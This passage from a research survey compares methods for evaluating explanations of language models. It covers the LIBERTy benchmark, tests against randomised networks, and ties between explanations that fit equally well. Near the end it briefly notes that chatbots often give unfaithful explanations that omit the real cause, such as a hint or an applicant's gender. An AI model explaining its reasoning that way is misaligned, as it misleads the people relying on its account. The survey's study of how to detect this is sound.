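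Causal Diagnosticity can only assess metrics that accept an explanation supplied from outside and give each explanation its own score. The first requirement rules out tests that insert words in the question and ask for a new explanation. The second rules out the correlations that Siegel and colleagues and Matton and colleagues compute over a whole dataset.

### Text with known causes

Edited models show which of two explanations should rank higher, but not how large an influence was. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of an influence by controlling how the input text is generated. It starts with a *structural causal model*, a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from the variables that influence it and random noise. In its dataset of job applications, for example, gender affects an applicant's quality only through factors such as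 education and work experience.

1. A program draws the applicant's characteristics from the equations and records the noise.
2. It picks a persona, with details such as motivations and skills, and a template based on the structure of a real personal statement.
3. GPT-4o writes the application from these ingredients, with the randomness in its word choice switched off.
4. The program changes one characteristic, keeps the noise, persona and template, and recalculates everything that depends on the change. GPT-4o then writes a second application.
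5. The model under study rates both. The difference in its output is the effect of the change for that applicant.

If GPT-4o sampled its words at random, the two applications could differ widely in content, and the difference in ratings would no longer reflect the change alone.

Suppose LIBERTy's equations give older applicants more experience. Changing an applicant's age from 25 to 45 then also lengthens her work history. If the probability of an "outstanding" rating rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the effect of age is 0.25. But a model that ignored age and counted only years of experience could produce the same result. A correct explanation that the model ignores age would then be marked wrong. LIBERTy's reference answers describe the model together with an assumed world, so they suit some questions but not others, such as whether an employer's model responds to age itself.

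In the other two datasets, a model predicts workplace violence from interviews with nurses and a disease from medical forum posts. Each dataset has 932 to 1,317 pairs of texts, averaging 310 to 350 words. Toker and colleagues explained five models: three small ones trained on the data, plus Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, which were not.

The study compared eight explanation methods that estimate the effect of a concept such as age. Five use *matching*. They search a collection for a similar text with the new value of the concept, then compare the explained model's outputs on the two texts. Another method has a language model rewrite the text with the concept changed. Of the remaining two, one erases the concept from the explained model's internal activity, and the other gives the concept a score based on Shapley values.

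The *error distance* measures how far an estimated effect is from the real one, and 0 is perfect. *Order-faithfulness* measures how often an explanation correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on each output probability. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.5. If changing education adds 0.30 to a probability and changing age adds 0.10, estimates of 0.60 and 0.20 are both too large but in the right order. The table leaves out the Shapley-based method, which Toker and colleagues tested only for effects averaged over a whole dataset.

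| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Order-faithfulness, DeBERTa | Order-faithfulness, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
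| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – |

The best method clearly leads when it explains DeBERTa, a small network trained to predict the same labels. The matching network had similar training, so the two may treat similar texts alike. On GPT-4o, the method leads general sentence similarity by only 0.03 in order-faithfulness, so its advantage on a large chatbot is smaller than its overall average advantage.

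Rewriting did poorly on LIBERTy, but rewriting by a language model beat matching on CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark in which people had edited restaurant reviews by hand. The two benchmarks thus rank the methods in opposite order, although both have carefully made reference answers. Toker and colleagues suggest that CEBaB rewarded imitation of human edits, because language models and people edit text in much the same way. LIBERTy may be biased towards matching, which draws on texts from the same generating process as the reference answers and so picks up how the concepts vary together. A language model rewriting the text has to guess how they vary.

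Toker and colleagues also report that some LLMs, including GPT-4o, react unusually little to demographic details. This holds for GPT-4o on the job applications, but on the nurse interviews it reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

LIBERTy compares explanation methods, not metrics, but a researcher could use it to check a metric by scoring the same methods with that metric and seeing whether the ranking agrees with the known effects. The texts are synthetic, but human reviewers found a sample of them fluent and confirmed that they expressed the intended concepts.

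### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain with MRI. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks needs similar controls against false findings. One is the randomisation test, in which a researcher replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers.

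*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applied this idea to image models in 2018. It showed that an edge detector, which has no access to the model, produces pictures much like some heat maps. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* did the same for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), using Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, SAEs got similar automated interpretability scores whether the underlying network was random or trained.

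The descriptions may still be accurate. A random network still turns the word "stop" into a distinct pattern of numbers, so a feature may respond reliably to that word, and it would be correct to describe the feature that way. The scores are misleading only if a researcher takes them as evidence that the features reflect something the model learned. Chen's test with shuffled descriptions instead checks whether the score depends on the description.

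*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to many random networks and calculates

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (1 + random networks)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

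One experiment applied the test to probes that used BERT's internal activity to predict whether film-review sentences were positive. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. This is probably because a random network still gives different words different numbers, so a probe can learn which words are common in positive reviews. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may well contain part-of-speech information, but much of it was already present in the representations of the individual words.

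A test against randomised copies of a model measures different things depending on which parts the researcher randomises. In an experiment on place names, the copies of a small Pythia model kept the learned word representations, and only the later layers were random. A probe on the word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. This fell to 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The comparison therefore isolates what the later layers add, whereas randomising the word representations too would have measured the contribution of the whole network.

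These experiments used small models and tested only probes. The method should be practical for larger models, because some controls, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the internal activity at one layer, need at most one extra forward pass.

### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation can score better on the real network than on a random one without being the only explanation that fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output could be attributed to A alone, to B alone, or to both. All three explanations predict the correct output for both inputs, so a metric that checks only those outputs gives each a perfect score. Choosing the simplest explanation rules out the one that uses both units, but the other two remain tied.

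An intervention can rule out an incorrect explanation. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the explanation based only on B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based only on A. A large model may have many such backup routes, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

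The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher would first state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The explanation's average error over those questions measures its quality. The researcher would report that error with its uncertainty, compare it with suitable controls, and list all explanations that fit about equally well instead of picking one.

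This proposal turns Shanklin and colleagues' point about choosing comparisons into a reporting rule. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their own method, as the paper acknowledges, but readers would at least see the choice. The proposal also doesn't cover studies of whether people understand an explanation.

### From constructed cases to ordinary use

The unfaithful explanations in Causal Diagnosticity contain a statement that is false by the standards of the edited model. Unfaithful explanations from ordinary chatbots often leave something out instead, such as a hint or an applicant's gender. A metric could be very good at detecting false statements but miss these omissions. Planted facts may also be easier to detect than natural reasons, as planted behaviours can be in auditing benchmarks.

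The results so far give little reason to expect rankings of metrics to hold in other settings. The best metric in the main experiment fell to about chance when the model wrote its own explanations, as models do in ordinary use. Unedited models have no reference answer to settle disagreements, such as the one Zaman and Srivastava found between the hint test and other metrics. Causal Diagnosticity can't settle that one either, because it can't assess the hint test. Sun similarly calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the metrics rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can change with the task and the model.

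A metric's failure on a constructed case is more informative than a pass, provided the case was a fair test. Paraphrasing scored unfaithful explanations higher than faithful ones on the counting task, which is a good reason not to rely on it for similar tasks. Simulatability's tied scores are not a good reason to avoid it for such tasks, because the two explanations in each pair supported the same answer.

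Evaluators could also build test cases closer to their own use. A lender might tell one copy of a chatbot to reject applicants with large debts and another to reject applicants who have just changed jobs. Both copies should then reject an applicant who has large debts and a new job. Citing either the debts or the job would be true of the applicant, but for each copy only one would match the rule it had received. A metric couldn't pass this test by detecting false statements about the applicant, though it might still pass by matching the explanation to the wording of the rule. The lender would also have to confirm that each copy followed its rule, for example by removing the debts or new job named in the rule and checking that the copy then approved the applicant.
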